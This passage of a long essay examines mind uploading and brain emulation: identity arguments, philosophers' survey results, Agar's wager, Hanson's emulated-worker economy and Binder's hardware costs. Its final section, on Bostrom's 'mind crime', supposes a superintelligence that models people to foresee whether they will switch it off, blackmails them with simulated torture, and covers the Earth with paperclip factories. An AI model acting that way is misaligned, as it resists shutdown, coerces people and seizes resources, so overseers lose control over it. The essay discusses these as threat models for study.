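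Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, two other philosophers in the Blackford and Broderick collection, doubt that even gradual uploading would preserve a person, because they think it raises the same problems as instant uploading. One is that ordinary objects follow continuous paths through space, while an uploaded person would have to jump from a skull to a computer somewhere else. If each neuron's work is transferred to a distant computer by radio, the jump still occurs, but in billions of small steps.

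The physicist Mark Gubrud thinks the whole debate depends on a hidden belief in souls. In a guest post for the *New Atlantis* blog Futurisms, he argues that Moravec's "pattern" and Kurzweil's "fundamental identity" are new names for a soul, something that can leave one body and enter another. He is not persuaded by the point that Moravec's patient would notice nothing, since someone standing next to an exploding bomb also notices nothing, because the brain is gone before it can react. Gubrud wrote the post before a transhumanist conference at Harvard. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who told Gubrud that he "would love to be uploaded", was due to explain there why uploading would not work.

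Gubrud is right about much of the language, since talk of transferring a mind assumes that there is a single thing to transfer. But a defender of psychological continuity doesn't need to believe in a soul. They can treat a person as a pattern that can recur in a different medium, as a sonata can be played on another piano. Awkwardly for this view, many pianists can play a sonata at once. If Anna is a pattern, then a million copies of her emulation are all Anna, and deleting one of them might not count as a death.

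### What philosophers think of uploading

The most useful evidence of expert opinion comes from the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers. Chalmers reports that in 2009 the organizers asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent thought the traveller dies. The answers depended heavily on people's theories of identity. Those who favoured a psychological view chose survival over death by 67 to 22 per cent, while those who favoured a biological view chose death by 70 to 12.

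The organizers repeated the survey in late 2020 with a broader group, and 1,785 people took part. They added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which about a thousand philosophers answered.

| Question in 2020 | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter with new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Philosophers were thus about twice as likely to call uploading death as to call it survival. Both procedures destroy the original and make a copy, but the teletransporter's copy is a living body. The larger vote for death for uploading therefore probably reflects doubts about computers as well as copies. Other answers fit this explanation. Psychological views of identity were the most popular, with 44 per cent, but 67 per cent of those who answered a question about Searle's room said that it doesn't understand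 Chinese.

The result shows that a thoughtful person could study the arguments and still refuse to upload. However, a vote cannot establish who is right, and only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited took part.

### A bet with one's life

Agar argues that refusal would be the only rational choice. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Blaise Pascal's argument that doubters should bet on the existence of God. People offered uploading must bet either that computers can think, as Kurzweil believes, or that they can't. Agar sets out the results as follows.

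| | Computers can think | Computers cannot think |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to upload | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live, with radical enhancements | You die, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

Agar allows that the odds may favour Kurzweil. Someone might be 80 per cent sure that computers can think and defend the idea vigorously in a seminar. But he argues that a 20 per cent chance that uploading would kill them is more than enough reason to refuse it.

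Whether it is enough depends on what the person stands to gain. Let L be the value of the life that someone can expect without uploading, U the value of the life they would have if they uploaded and survived, and q the probability that uploading kills them. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet when

(1 − q) × U > L, or equivalently U/L > 1/(1 − q).

If q is 0.2, the uploaded life has to be worth more than 1.25 times the biological one. Someone who followed the philosophers' vote and set q at 0.54 would need it to be worth about 2.2 times as much. Both seem achievable if uploading offers thousands of extra years and a far greater intellect.

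So Agar needs to show that U is not much larger than L, and he gives three reasons. First, people don't value gains in proportion to their size. Most would rather have a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, though the two are worth the same on average. Second, modest enhancements would satisfy most of people's desires, such as staying healthy, learning languages and playing better bridge. Third, radical enhancement might make people stop caring about things they value now. A parent would be horrified to learn that in a few years she would have no interest in her children's welfare.

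Agar also expects people's biological lives to lengthen before uploading arrives. He draws on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's prediction that medicine will one day add years to people's lives faster than they use them up. Healthy people with centuries ahead of them would have a great deal to lose by uploading.

In *Searle's wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy replies that nobody could live by a rule against doing anything that might cause death, since it would forbid even driving to a restaurant, which carries a small risk. Agar's article avoids part of this objection by conceding that a tiny probability of death would not be enough. But people do accept some risk of death for quite small benefits, and the size of the risk matters.

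The wager is most convincing for healthy people with good medical care, and it fails for the dying. If L is a few painful months, U/L is enormous, and uploading can be a good bet even when it will probably fail. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness. For a person who has already died and left a preserved brain, L is close to zero. With a destructive scan, she could lose only the chance that doctors will some day revive the brain itself, a possibility Chalmers also mentions.

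Superintelligence might change the order of events that Agar expects. Emulation could follow superintelligence within a year or a few years, according to the estimates in the previous section. Treatments for ageing might come as quickly, but proving that they add decades to people's lives could take longer, and people would keep dying in the meantime.

### Must people keep up with the machines?

Chalmers begins his essay on uploading with a different motive. To match the speed and capacity of machines, he writes, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely." This is very likely true, because neurons are slow and a skull holds only so many of them. But it gives people a reason to upload only if they want or need to match the machines.

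Many people would have no need to become emulations. Chess players kept playing after computers overtook them. In a world where machines do most of the work, a retired bus driver with a secure income could enjoy her garden without understanding the latest physics. Her security would depend on whether the machines, or the people who controlled them, continued to respect her property and her vote.

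Agar sees little chance of a stable agreement between people whose powers stay roughly the same and uploaded beings whose powers keep growing. The sociologist James Hughes is more hopeful, and argues that a democracy could treat everyone as equals whatever their abilities. If Agar is right, his own wager is weaker, because staying biological would be less valuable. People might upload out of fear of what would happen to them otherwise.

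Competition among people could have a similar effect. Most Americans expect that people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if such implants became widespread, according to Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* (2022). An accountant might want one only because her colleagues had them. People could feel the same pressure to upload, but uploading is so much more drastic that many would probably change jobs first.

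Becoming an emulation wouldn't be enough to keep up with a superintelligence. An emulated person would also have to accept one redesign after another. Chalmers believes that a person could survive even a complete change of mental architecture if it happened gradually and each stage remembered and resembled the one before. But the resulting mind would no longer be an emulation of anyone, so a population determined to keep up might end up with few recognizably human minds.

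The wish to live longer is more widespread than the wish to compete, and biological life extension may satisfy it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 45 per cent of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41 per cent said they would not. One reader of *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a blog post about informal polls of Americans, remarked that living forever in perfect health had much more support than other transhumanist ideas. The reader suspected that the wording was responsible, because the question asked what respondents would choose for themselves rather than what would be good for the world. Living forever in perfect health does not require a computer, so such answers are weak evidence of demand for emulation.

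### Who might say yes

Pollsters have rarely asked about uploading, but they have asked about brain implants, which are a much smaller step. In YouGov's international poll *Computer chip technology*, 20 per cent of respondents said they would consider having a chip in their brain, including 38 per cent in India, 35 per cent in Indonesia, and 11 per cent in both the United States and Britain. In Britain, 79 per cent ruled it out. People who refuse a chip are unlikely to volunteer to have their whole brain sliced for uploading, unless they are dying.

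In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied attitudes to uploading. They built a website that told the stories of two uploaded men through scenes from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*, and 128 people explored it for an average of 71 minutes. Thornton and colleagues report that favourable opinions have become more common in recent years, and that a growing number of people would upload if their body were dying. The benefit participants mentioned most was staying in touch with loved ones. Just over half would want a physical body after uploading, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option.

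The sample was small, and the participants had just spent over an hour with two sympathetic characters who survive the procedure, so the study can't show how many people in general would agree. But it does suggest that dying people are the most likely to choose the procedure, as the reasoning behind Agar's wager would predict, and that many of them would want to return to ordinary life in a body, which has little to do with matching the speed of machines.

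Religious belief might discourage some people from uploading. In the Pew survey, 79 per cent of white evangelical Protestants in the United States said that widespread use of brain chips would be meddling with nature, while 61 per cent of atheists saw it as no different from other ways of trying to better ourselves. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) found a milder division over uploading. Its 1,007 participants read about a scientist who has tiny robots replace his neurons one by one. His body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants then rated the morality of his decision from 1 to 7. The average was 4.58 among those who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers.

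Believers thus came out close to the middle of the scale, far from wanting a ban. But approving of a stranger's choice is easier than making it yourself, and the story removed the greatest doubt by having the scientist wake up. Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved less, whatever they believed about an afterlife. Earlier research had linked approval to fear of death. In one earlier study, religious people disapproved more in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. Religious opposition may therefore vary by country, and customers could travel to escape a national ban.

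In his introduction to *Intelligence Unbound*, Damien Broderick argues that the philosophical dispute hardly matters in practice. People who believe they will survive will buy the service as soon as it exists, and their emulations will have no regrets because they will share the buyers' beliefs. Chalmers similarly predicts that if gradual uploading happens, the idea that it kills people will come to seem "faintly ridiculous", since uploaded friends and relatives will carry on as before.

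Uploaded people's testimony would be worthless as evidence that they had survived, however persuasive it was. DigiDave, the emulation of Dave, will say he survived even if Dave is dead and DigiDave is a new person or an unconscious machine. The emulations might therefore never complain even if uploading killed every customer, so demand would probably grow after the first few apparent successes.

Even a small minority would create a large demand for scans. About 60 million people die each year. If one in a hundred of them wanted a scan, there would be 600,000 customers a year. On the extrapolation from Binder's figures, the scanning industry could not handle that many a year for nearly two decades.

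The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce, whom Gubrud quotes, called Kurzweil's vision of a voluntary mass exit from the human species "sociologically implausible to say the least". The polls support him for now. Cautious people may also face a practical obstacle. Chalmers would be happy to upload gradually but would hesitate over a destructive scan, which may be the only method available if it is physically impossible to scan a living brain safely.

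Most people who have ever lived left no preserved brain and cannot choose to be emulated, so somebody else would need a reason to emulate them. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct some of them from writings, recordings, medical data and the memories of others, but he is not sure that our successors would bother to do this for everyone. He plans to write about uploading in the hope that somebody will rebuild him "if only to prove me wrong."

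### What conscious copies would be owed

If an emulation of Anna can feel pain and fear death, she has much the same moral claims on others as the original Anna. It would be wrong to torture her or to delete her against her will. This is true even if the emulation is a new person who wrongly believes she once had a body, because any person has these claims, whether or not she is Anna.

Copying would multiply these claims very quickly. Taylor Belrose's *AIs are not people* (2026) quotes a passage in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much life in digital form. If a month of digital life counted as much as a month of human life, that would be a powerful reason to favour digital minds whenever resources were scarce. Copies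 could also overwhelm institutions that rely on counting people. For example, a candidate who made a million copies of herself before an election would win most contests in which the copies could vote.

A million copies of a mind may not matter a million times as much as one. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) asks whether living exactly the same happy life a thousand times, on a thousand isolated computers, would be a thousand times as good as living it once. One answer is that every life has value and the values add up. Another is that only one life has taken place, in an unusual way, in which case a vast number of identical emulations might matter no more than one. In practice, copies that met different people or did different work would soon have different lives, so the problem would mostly not arise.

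Belrose, who used to study the inner workings of AI systems, finds these conclusions unacceptable enough to cast doubt on the idea that software can be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a being's moral status doesn't depend on what it is made of or how it came into existence, and Belrose rejects both assumptions. In Belrose's view, a living creature is a unique individual that develops by itself and can never return to an earlier state. Belrose argues that anything that can be paused, reset or copied, as a program can, has no experiences however intelligent it becomes, and this would include an emulation of Anna.

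It is hard to see why being able to back up a mind should prevent it from having experiences. People would not lose consciousness if somebody invented a machine that could duplicate a living brain atom by atom. Belrose also points to the different histories of organisms and computers, but an emulation inherits much of its structure from a brain that grew by itself. The belief that emulations would be conscious could also have alarming consequences and still be true. Belrose more plausibly warns that a society which gave copyable minds equal rights, without limiting how many anyone could make, might soon leave ordinary people with very little say.

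Whether governments regard emulations as people affects the chance of mass emulation. A government that did would have more reason to require consent for each copy and to restrict their numbers than one that regarded them as mindless software. Large emulated populations may therefore be most likely where governments deny that emulations are people, whether or not those governments are right.

These moral questions also apply to other artificial intelligences. Kent points out that people could presumably copy any artificial intelligence, which would raise similar questions if it has any ethical weight. Experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought machine learning more likely than brain simulation to produce the first digital mind. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent of those who answered a question on other minds accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27 per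 cent rejected the idea. A machine that was not copied from a human might want things, or suffer when it failed to get them, without showing it in ways people recognize from human faces and voices. If superintelligent machines can have experiences, their treatment will matter from the start, even if nobody ever scans a human brain.

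## Whether emulated humans would be run as workers

Demand for labour could fill computers with emulated people much faster than the wish to go on living would, because an employer might want a million copies of the same good worker, while someone who uploads to survive needs only one emulation. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that this would happen, provided that emulation arrives before any other kind of AI can do what people do.

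### Hanson's economy of copies

In the section "If A.I. Is Hard" of *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson supposes that designing a human-level mind from scratch is one of the hardest tasks engineers ever attempt, while computers keep getting cheaper. Engineers might then learn to copy a mind before they could design one, much as a programmer can move old software to a new computer without understanding how it works. Emulated people would then be the only software able to do everything a human worker does.

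Hanson then imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. If somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees as long as she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. Her copies reason the same way. A copy could also borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its fees. The copying stops only when fees fall to the lowest income she would accept. Other lawyers could refuse to be copied, but their fees would still fall because one willing lawyer can supply the whole market. Hanson told Gizmodo that an employer could train one good lawyer and then make "a billion copies".

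*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends this to a whole society. "Em" is Hanson's word for an emulation. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware once engineers have scanned about a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive originals. These copies might work twelve hours a day, typically at a thousand times human speed, and most would be temporary, ending after one short task. Biological people could no longer earn wages, but those with investments would quickly grow rich. The economy would double every month or so, and the whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time.

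Two comparisons decide whether an employer would hire an emulation. Let h be the cost of the hardware for an hour of emulated work, w the wage of a human who could do the same work, and a the price of getting it from some other AI. The employer chooses the emulation only if

h < w and h < a.

Copying pushes the emulated worker's wage down towards h, but not below it for long, since nobody keeps renting hardware at a loss. Hanson's scenario assumes that h is far below w. It also assumes that no other AI can do most jobs, so the second comparison rarely arises.

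The scenario therefore gives little support to the entailment claim. Hanson expects other AI to be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive, and the economy to double many times before that AI reaches human level. He describes billions of emulated workers in a world without superintelligence, a possibility the independence view allows.

### Hanson on the order of arrival

Hanson's ordering depended on slow progress in AI. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had moved towards human ability in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, with no acceleration. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, and Hanson thought emulation might be ready within a century.

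Some critics agreed that emulation would come first but thought that fast emulated researchers would invent other AI within hours. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, by counting economic doublings. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of AI research correspond to twenty doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months. Emulated workers fast enough to fit a century-long career into each month would live through a thousand years in that time. Hanson also doubted that adding more researchers would shorten the wait much. Some studies find that progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about ten times as fast.

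This is a reasonable answer if other AI is only halfway to human level when the first emulation starts running. If it has already reached human level by then, the same arithmetic means there would be no age of em.

Hanson has moved partway towards accepting that possibility. In 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. After the language model GPT-3 appeared, he still guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview from about ten years after the book, he says that emulation is not obviously the first kind of AI people will get, but still has "a substantial chance" of being the first to reach human level. He also gives his scenario "at least a 1% chance", which is his threshold for a future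 that deserves a book, not his best estimate. He now fears that the age of em "will be put off for longer than I had hoped".

Even a substantial chance looks generous in late 2026, when AI systems are proving famous conjectures and neuroscientists cannot yet emulate a worm.

### Why a superintelligence would make emulated workers obsolete

If superintelligence comes first, a superintelligent machine, or a simpler program that it designs, could do nearly any job at least as well as an emulated person, and probably more cheaply. The brain is made of cells and evolved within the limits of chemistry, and much of its activity serves to run a body. A faithful emulation has to reproduce all of this, but engineers who want a program to draft contracts can leave out the parts that control balance and movement.

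Hanson's reasoning about copies applies to these programs too. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models machine intelligence in general. Machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive, but wages can fall once machines take over most jobs. His 1994 essay compares having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave the owner hardly any reason to work except for pleasure. With such AIs available, an emulated lawyer would be no more employable than a living one.

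Economists commonly argue from comparative advantage that people might keep some jobs even if AI did everything better. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that machines very different from people could leave many jobs that people did better.

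Comparative advantage protects biological workers because nobody can convert a secretary's brain into a surgeon's. It gives emulations much less protection, because the chips that run an emulated secretary could run AI instead. An emulation is worth running only if its work is worth more than all the work AI could do on the same chips.

### What an emulation would cost to run

Binder's 2026 memo gives figures for that comparison, starting from a fairly detailed model in the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. A program that updates all 170 trillion synapses ten thousand times a second needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98 per cent of them for synapses. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all these updates would occur when no signal had arrived. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal arrived would need between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, even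 with learning rules included.

Memory then becomes the limit, because the program has to keep the state of every synapse, active or idle, where the processors can reach it quickly. Binder measures hardware in units of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. In his central case, the emulation leaves out many of the weakest synapses and still needs about two petabytes, which takes roughly 20,000 chips. He considers anything from 10,000 to 40,000 plausible. At $2 per chip per hour, running one emulated person would cost about $40,000 an hour.

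The emulation would also be much slower than Hanson's typical worker, which runs at a thousand times human speed. It advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, and the calculations for the neurons alone take 11. At ten times human speed, each step would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for those calculations. Binder therefore expects emulations to run at between one and five times human speed on this kind of hardware. The largest simulation so far, from 2024, used 14,000 chips to run 86 billion much simpler neurons at about 1/120 of real speed.

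An hour's worth of emulated work would thus cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that Binder estimates for a senior human professional. Hanson told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the age of em begins when emulations are cheap enough to displace people from almost all jobs. By that definition, emulations on today's chips would not start the age of em even if no other AI existed.

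Emulated workers compare even less favorably with AI. An emulated analyst who took several hours to write a 2,000-word memo would cost more than $100,000, while a current AI model can write one for a few cents. This ratio of about a million exaggerates the gap, since the model may need many drafts or a lot of checking. It is fairer to compare uses of the same hardware. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies of a future superintelligent model that needed a hundred chips per copy. One emulated worker would not be worth more than those 200 copies in any ordinary job.

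Binder's figures describe early emulations on hardware from the 2020s, so they are weak evidence about what is ultimately possible. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield conjectures that simulating a person will always take more energy than the person uses, which would be a more permanent obstacle. He estimates that simulating a roundworm's nervous system takes about 2,000 times the energy of the living worm. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it used about 50,000 times as much energy as Lee did in the same two hours. Binder's 20,000 chips fit this pattern. At about 700 watts each, they would draw 14 megawatts, or some 140,000 times the power of a human body.

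However, these examples show only that today's machines are wasteful. Programs that play Go better than that version of AlphaGo now run on home computers. Hanson expects that emulations will eventually run on reversible hardware, which would avoid most of the energy loss in ordinary chips, and that they will need much less energy than a brain. Nobody has built such hardware at a useful scale, but Winfield doesn't identify a law of physics that rules it out.

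### The hardware for a billion people

A billion emulations at 20,000 chips each would need 2 × 10¹³ chips. Binder forecasts that the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 will be equivalent to 100 million H100s, so the emulations would need 200,000 times that supply. They would also use about 4,000 times as much electricity as the world now generates. The entire 2027 chip supply could run 5,000 emulations, and one per cent of it could run 50.

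Other estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind are far lower. Binder cites a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second that Joseph Carlsmith published in 2020, and Hanson assumed the same figure in 1994. An H100 chip performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on its general-purpose circuits, so by this estimate fifteen chips would be enough for one mind. The chip reaches about 10¹⁵ on its matrix-multiplication circuits, which AI models depend on but detailed brain simulations cannot use.

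| Assumption about one mind | Chips per mind | Chips for a billion minds | Multiple of the 2027 supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's central estimate | 20,000 | 2 × 10¹³ | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, general-purpose circuits | 15 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 150 |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, matrix circuits | 1 | 10⁹ | 10 |

The estimates differ so much because Carlsmith estimated how much computing it takes to perform the brain's tasks by any method, while Binder estimated how much it takes to work out what each synapse in one particular brain will do. A pocket calculator, for example, can add up a column of figures without emulating an accountant's brain, and it needs far fewer operations than such an emulation would.

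The lower figure also covers only calculation. If the program still had to keep two petabytes of synapse data in fast memory, each mind would need over 20,000 chips however little arithmetic it did. Engineers would also have to compress that data to reach the bottom rows of the table.

One way to do this is distillation, in which engineers train a smaller neural network to reproduce what a larger system does. Binder thinks it might capture a few seconds of an emulation's behaviour with fairly little computation. He is much less confident that it could capture how beliefs and memories develop over years, because engineers might have to run the full emulation for years to produce the training data. If they trained the small network only on what the emulated Anna said and did, they would get a behavioural model like the chatbot, though a much better one. A network that copied the activity of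 each region of her brain could more plausibly be called an emulation. So some of the cheapest ways to run a billion workers "based on" human brains might involve no human minds.

### Whether the workers would stay human

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec imagines a free market in which uploaded people and AIs sell their work to buy memory and computing time. Those who earn too little to cover their needs shrink and disappear, or merge with others. Moravec expects that a human "would likely fare poorly". An uploaded person can deal with data only after software has made it look physical, with other programs appearing as animals or demons, files as books and accounts as piles of gold. The person's mind then has to turn the gold back into numbers. The AIs work with the numbers directly, which saves the computing time that both conversions take.

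Moravec thinks a few people might make a living from "human-flavored art". The others would be under pressure to economize. They would first give up the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, keeping only the details they notice. They would still be slower than the AIs, so they might buy replacements for their inner mental processes from the AIs. Each purchase would make sense, but the final mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

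He probably overestimated the body's share of the cost. Hanson notes that a luxurious virtual environment takes very little computing, and Binder estimates that nearly all the expense comes from the synapses. This increases the pressure, because an emulated person who wants to save money has to give up parts of the brain.

Employers might modify emulated workers without waiting for them to choose it. The opening participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, imagines an employer called "The Boss" who wants a workforce of emulations to produce more, concentrate on the task and attract no attention from regulators or protesters. Engineers could make any neuron in an emulation fire, or change how strongly it responds to a chemical, to alter what the worker finds pleasant. They could also test billions of variations and undo their mistakes, which a brain surgeon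 cannot do. The Boss would keep the profitable changes and would prefer workers who were not persons at all, since nobody would owe them anything. After enough changes the workers would be brain-inspired machines, so an economy of human emulations would not last for any length of time.

This argument depends on emulations being easy to improve, which Hanson denies. In his scenario, engineers can switch an emulation on or off, copy it, erase it or change its speed, but they understand too little about its mind to make more than a limited set of adjustments to it. He compares studying a brain's circuits to reading another programmer's tangled code. Binder's warning that small errors could change an emulated person's character supports Hanson's view, because deliberate changes could do the same.

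Hanson would probably be right if engineers had copied brains without understanding them. But the entailment claim assumes that superintelligence exists, and a superintelligence would be much better than human engineers at working out what a circuit does and how to improve it. The claim also needs the emulated workers to stay human, yet the case that they would be altered is strongest when a superintelligence exists.

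The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion without assuming that emulations would be rewired. In a 2016 piece for Econlib, he argued that employers would copy the most robot-like people, so emulations would differ only modestly from other AI. Such selection wouldn't count against mass emulation, because a billion copies of one obedient, hard-working man would still be a billion computed human minds.

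### Lower costs, particular people and great wealth

Cheaper computing will bring the cost of an emulation below $40,000 an hour, but it will also lower the cost of AI, which runs on the same chips. If the price of those chips falls by a factor of a thousand, h and a both fall by the same factor, and the employer's choice stays the same. Emulation becomes more competitive only through savings that AI cannot share. Computers built around large amounts of cheap memory might provide some, and Binder suggests that discarding the weakest synapses could reduce the memory needed by a factor of two to ten. Cutting the cost of emulation by a factor of 40 to 200 would make emulated professionals as cheap as living ones. That would be enough to make Hanson's scenario viable again in a world without other human-level AI, but it would not make emulations competitive in a world with superintelligence.

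A ban on advanced AI could also create demand for emulated workers. Binder considers a moratorium the best case for them, but gives only about a 1 per cent chance that a moratorium will be maintained and emulations will be useful for safety. Where there is no ban, employers would need emulated workers only if they could not use the superintelligence that helped to develop emulation.

Some work may require a particular person, so an AI couldn't win it just by being cheaper. If Anna had left money to a school, the trustees might want her own decision about how to spend it rather than a prediction of that decision. Governments might want copies of a trusted official during a crisis. Binder doubts this would be worth the cost. Living people can supply human judgement for much less, and engineers can inspect and test an AI more thoroughly than they could an emulated official.

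Even where the demand is real, it would usually be small. The trustees need one Anna, perhaps for an hour a year. If a billion families each consulted an emulated relative that rarely, only about 114,000 emulations would be running at any moment. Running them would take 2.3 billion chips, or 23 times the 2027 supply, compared with 200,000 times if all billion ran continuously. So this reply could support predicting a large archive of emulations run occasionally, but not an emulated workforce.

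Great wealth is a better answer to the problem of scale, because a rich civilization can afford things that earn nothing, just as people still keep horses now that cars do their work. If the supply of chips doubled every year, the rate Binder suggested for a fully automated economy, it would be 200,000 times larger after eighteen years, and after about twenty-four years a billion emulations would take up one per cent of it. As a distant limit, Moravec calculated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that if every hundred atoms in the solar system stored one bit, they could hold 10³⁰ cities of a million people each, along with their simulated surroundings.

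Wealth on that scale makes mass emulation affordable, but somebody must still want it for a reason other than labor. The earlier worked example assumed a 0.3 probability that people would want emulated workers. If superintelligence reduces this to 0.05 and the motives remain independent, the probability of mass emulation falls only from 0.56 to 0.48, because people might still upload to survive and researchers might still want human subjects.

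## Whether superintelligent systems would simulate people for prediction, research or company

Uploaded survivors and emulated workers both start as scans of a person's brain. A superintelligence could run human minds without scanning anyone. It might generate them from general knowledge of brains, as in the case of Tomas, or infer them from what it had seen living people do. It might do this only to learn how people behave.

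### Mind crime

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term "mind crime" for harm that a machine does to minds inside its own computations. People normally care about what happens in a computer only because of its effects outside, so this harm would be easy to overlook. Filled out a little, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence needs to understand people, for instance to bargain with them or to foresee whether they will try to switch it off.
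2. To predict them accurately, it builds detailed models of human minds.
3. A model that is detailed enough may be conscious, as an emulation may be.
4. The machine runs such models in great numbers, exposes them to different situations and records their reactions.
5. It deletes each model that has nothing more to teach it.

Bostrom imagines trillions of these simulations and compares their fate to that of laboratory rats, which scientists kill when an experiment ends. If the simulated people matter as much as ordinary people, killing them might be equivalent to genocide. He doesn't claim that creating conscious simulations is always wrong, since much depends on how good their lives are. He also suggests uses unrelated to research, such as a machine threatening to torture simulated people to blackmail somebody who cares about them.

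Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) describes the central problem with a comparison from astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with combinations of circles that looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers deduced that Neptune existed from irregularities in the path of Uranus, which required them to calculate, moment by moment, where a simplified Uranus should be. Similarly, the most accurate model of a person might work through the person's thoughts. A good enough model of Yudkowsky would answer yes if asked whether it was conscious, for much the same reasons that he does.

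On this account, a machine could accidentally create and kill people while looking for the best explanation of what it observes. A scientist rejects many hypotheses before finding a good one, and a machine might reject trillions, some of them people "who die when they are disproven". Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of a machine that is unsure how a man called Fred feels. It might consider millions of versions of Fred, and the unhappy versions might really suffer.

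Are trillions of simulations plausible? Suppose a machine wants to know how likely a mayor is to accept an offer, and runs a simulated mayor n times with small differences at the start. If the true probability is p, the estimate will typically be wrong by about

√(p(1 − p)/n).

When the probability being estimated is 0.5, a hundred simulation runs give a standard error of five percentage points, and ten thousand give half a point. A trillion runs would reduce the error to 0.00005 of a point, which is more precision than almost any plan could use. Large numbers of runs are therefore more likely to come from modelling many people than from simulating one person many times. A hundred runs for each of the world's 8.3 billion people would total 830 billion.

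Binder estimates that an emulation would need 20,000 chips. If a machine ran over 800 billion emulations for one minute each at normal speed, the world's chip supply, as he forecasts it for 2027, would need more than 300 years to finish the runs. They would contain about 1.6 million years of experience in total. A machine could therefore create far more simulated people than have ever lived and still produce less experience than a large city does in a year. Whether this is mass emulation depends on whether one counts the minds or the time they live through.

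Bostrom gives a reason why a machine might not stop at a sensible number of simulations. A machine told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it might keep counting them, and building computers to check its reasoning, for as long as it could. A machine that treated its predictions the same way would always have a reason to run another simulation. Designers could avoid this by making the machine take into account the resources it uses, but Bostrom warns that people can easily think they have solved this kind of problem when they haven't.

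### What a machine would want with people

Defenders of the independence view can reply that intelligence does not determine goals. *Superintelligence 12*, another part of the online guide to Bostrom's book, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as saying that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bostrom agrees. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would have no interest in human minds for their own sake.

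Greater intelligence would not necessarily make a machine interested in people, but there is also no reason to think that it would remove an interest the machine already had. *Why we are almost certainly not in a computer simulation* (2021), a short philosophical note, argues that beings able to simulate our universe could make themselves almost arbitrarily intelligent, and would then lose interest in us almost at once. But a machine built to study human history might continue to study it, and do so better, after becoming a million times more intelligent.

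The reply is much weaker against Bostrom's mind crime scenario, in which the machine simulates people as a means to something else. A burglar who cares nothing about a family still wants to know when they go out. Similarly, a machine that wanted to cover the Earth with paperclip factories would need to know who might stop it. This motive could be short-lived, though, because once nobody was able to interfere, the machine could use its chips for something else.

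*Our Reality*, an essay which suggests that a paperclip maximizer is running our world, offers a longer-lasting motive. A machine that expected to meet rivals from other planets might simulate many civilizations to learn what sorts of superintelligence they tend to build. It could then decide how much of its resources to put into weapons and which rivals it might trade with. The simulations would use only a small share of the resources of a machine that controlled thousands of galaxies. But the machine would be trying to learn its rivals' values, and the inner lives of the people who built those rivals would matter only if small details of those lives affected the outcome. It might learn more from rough models of a great many civilizations than from faithful models of a few.

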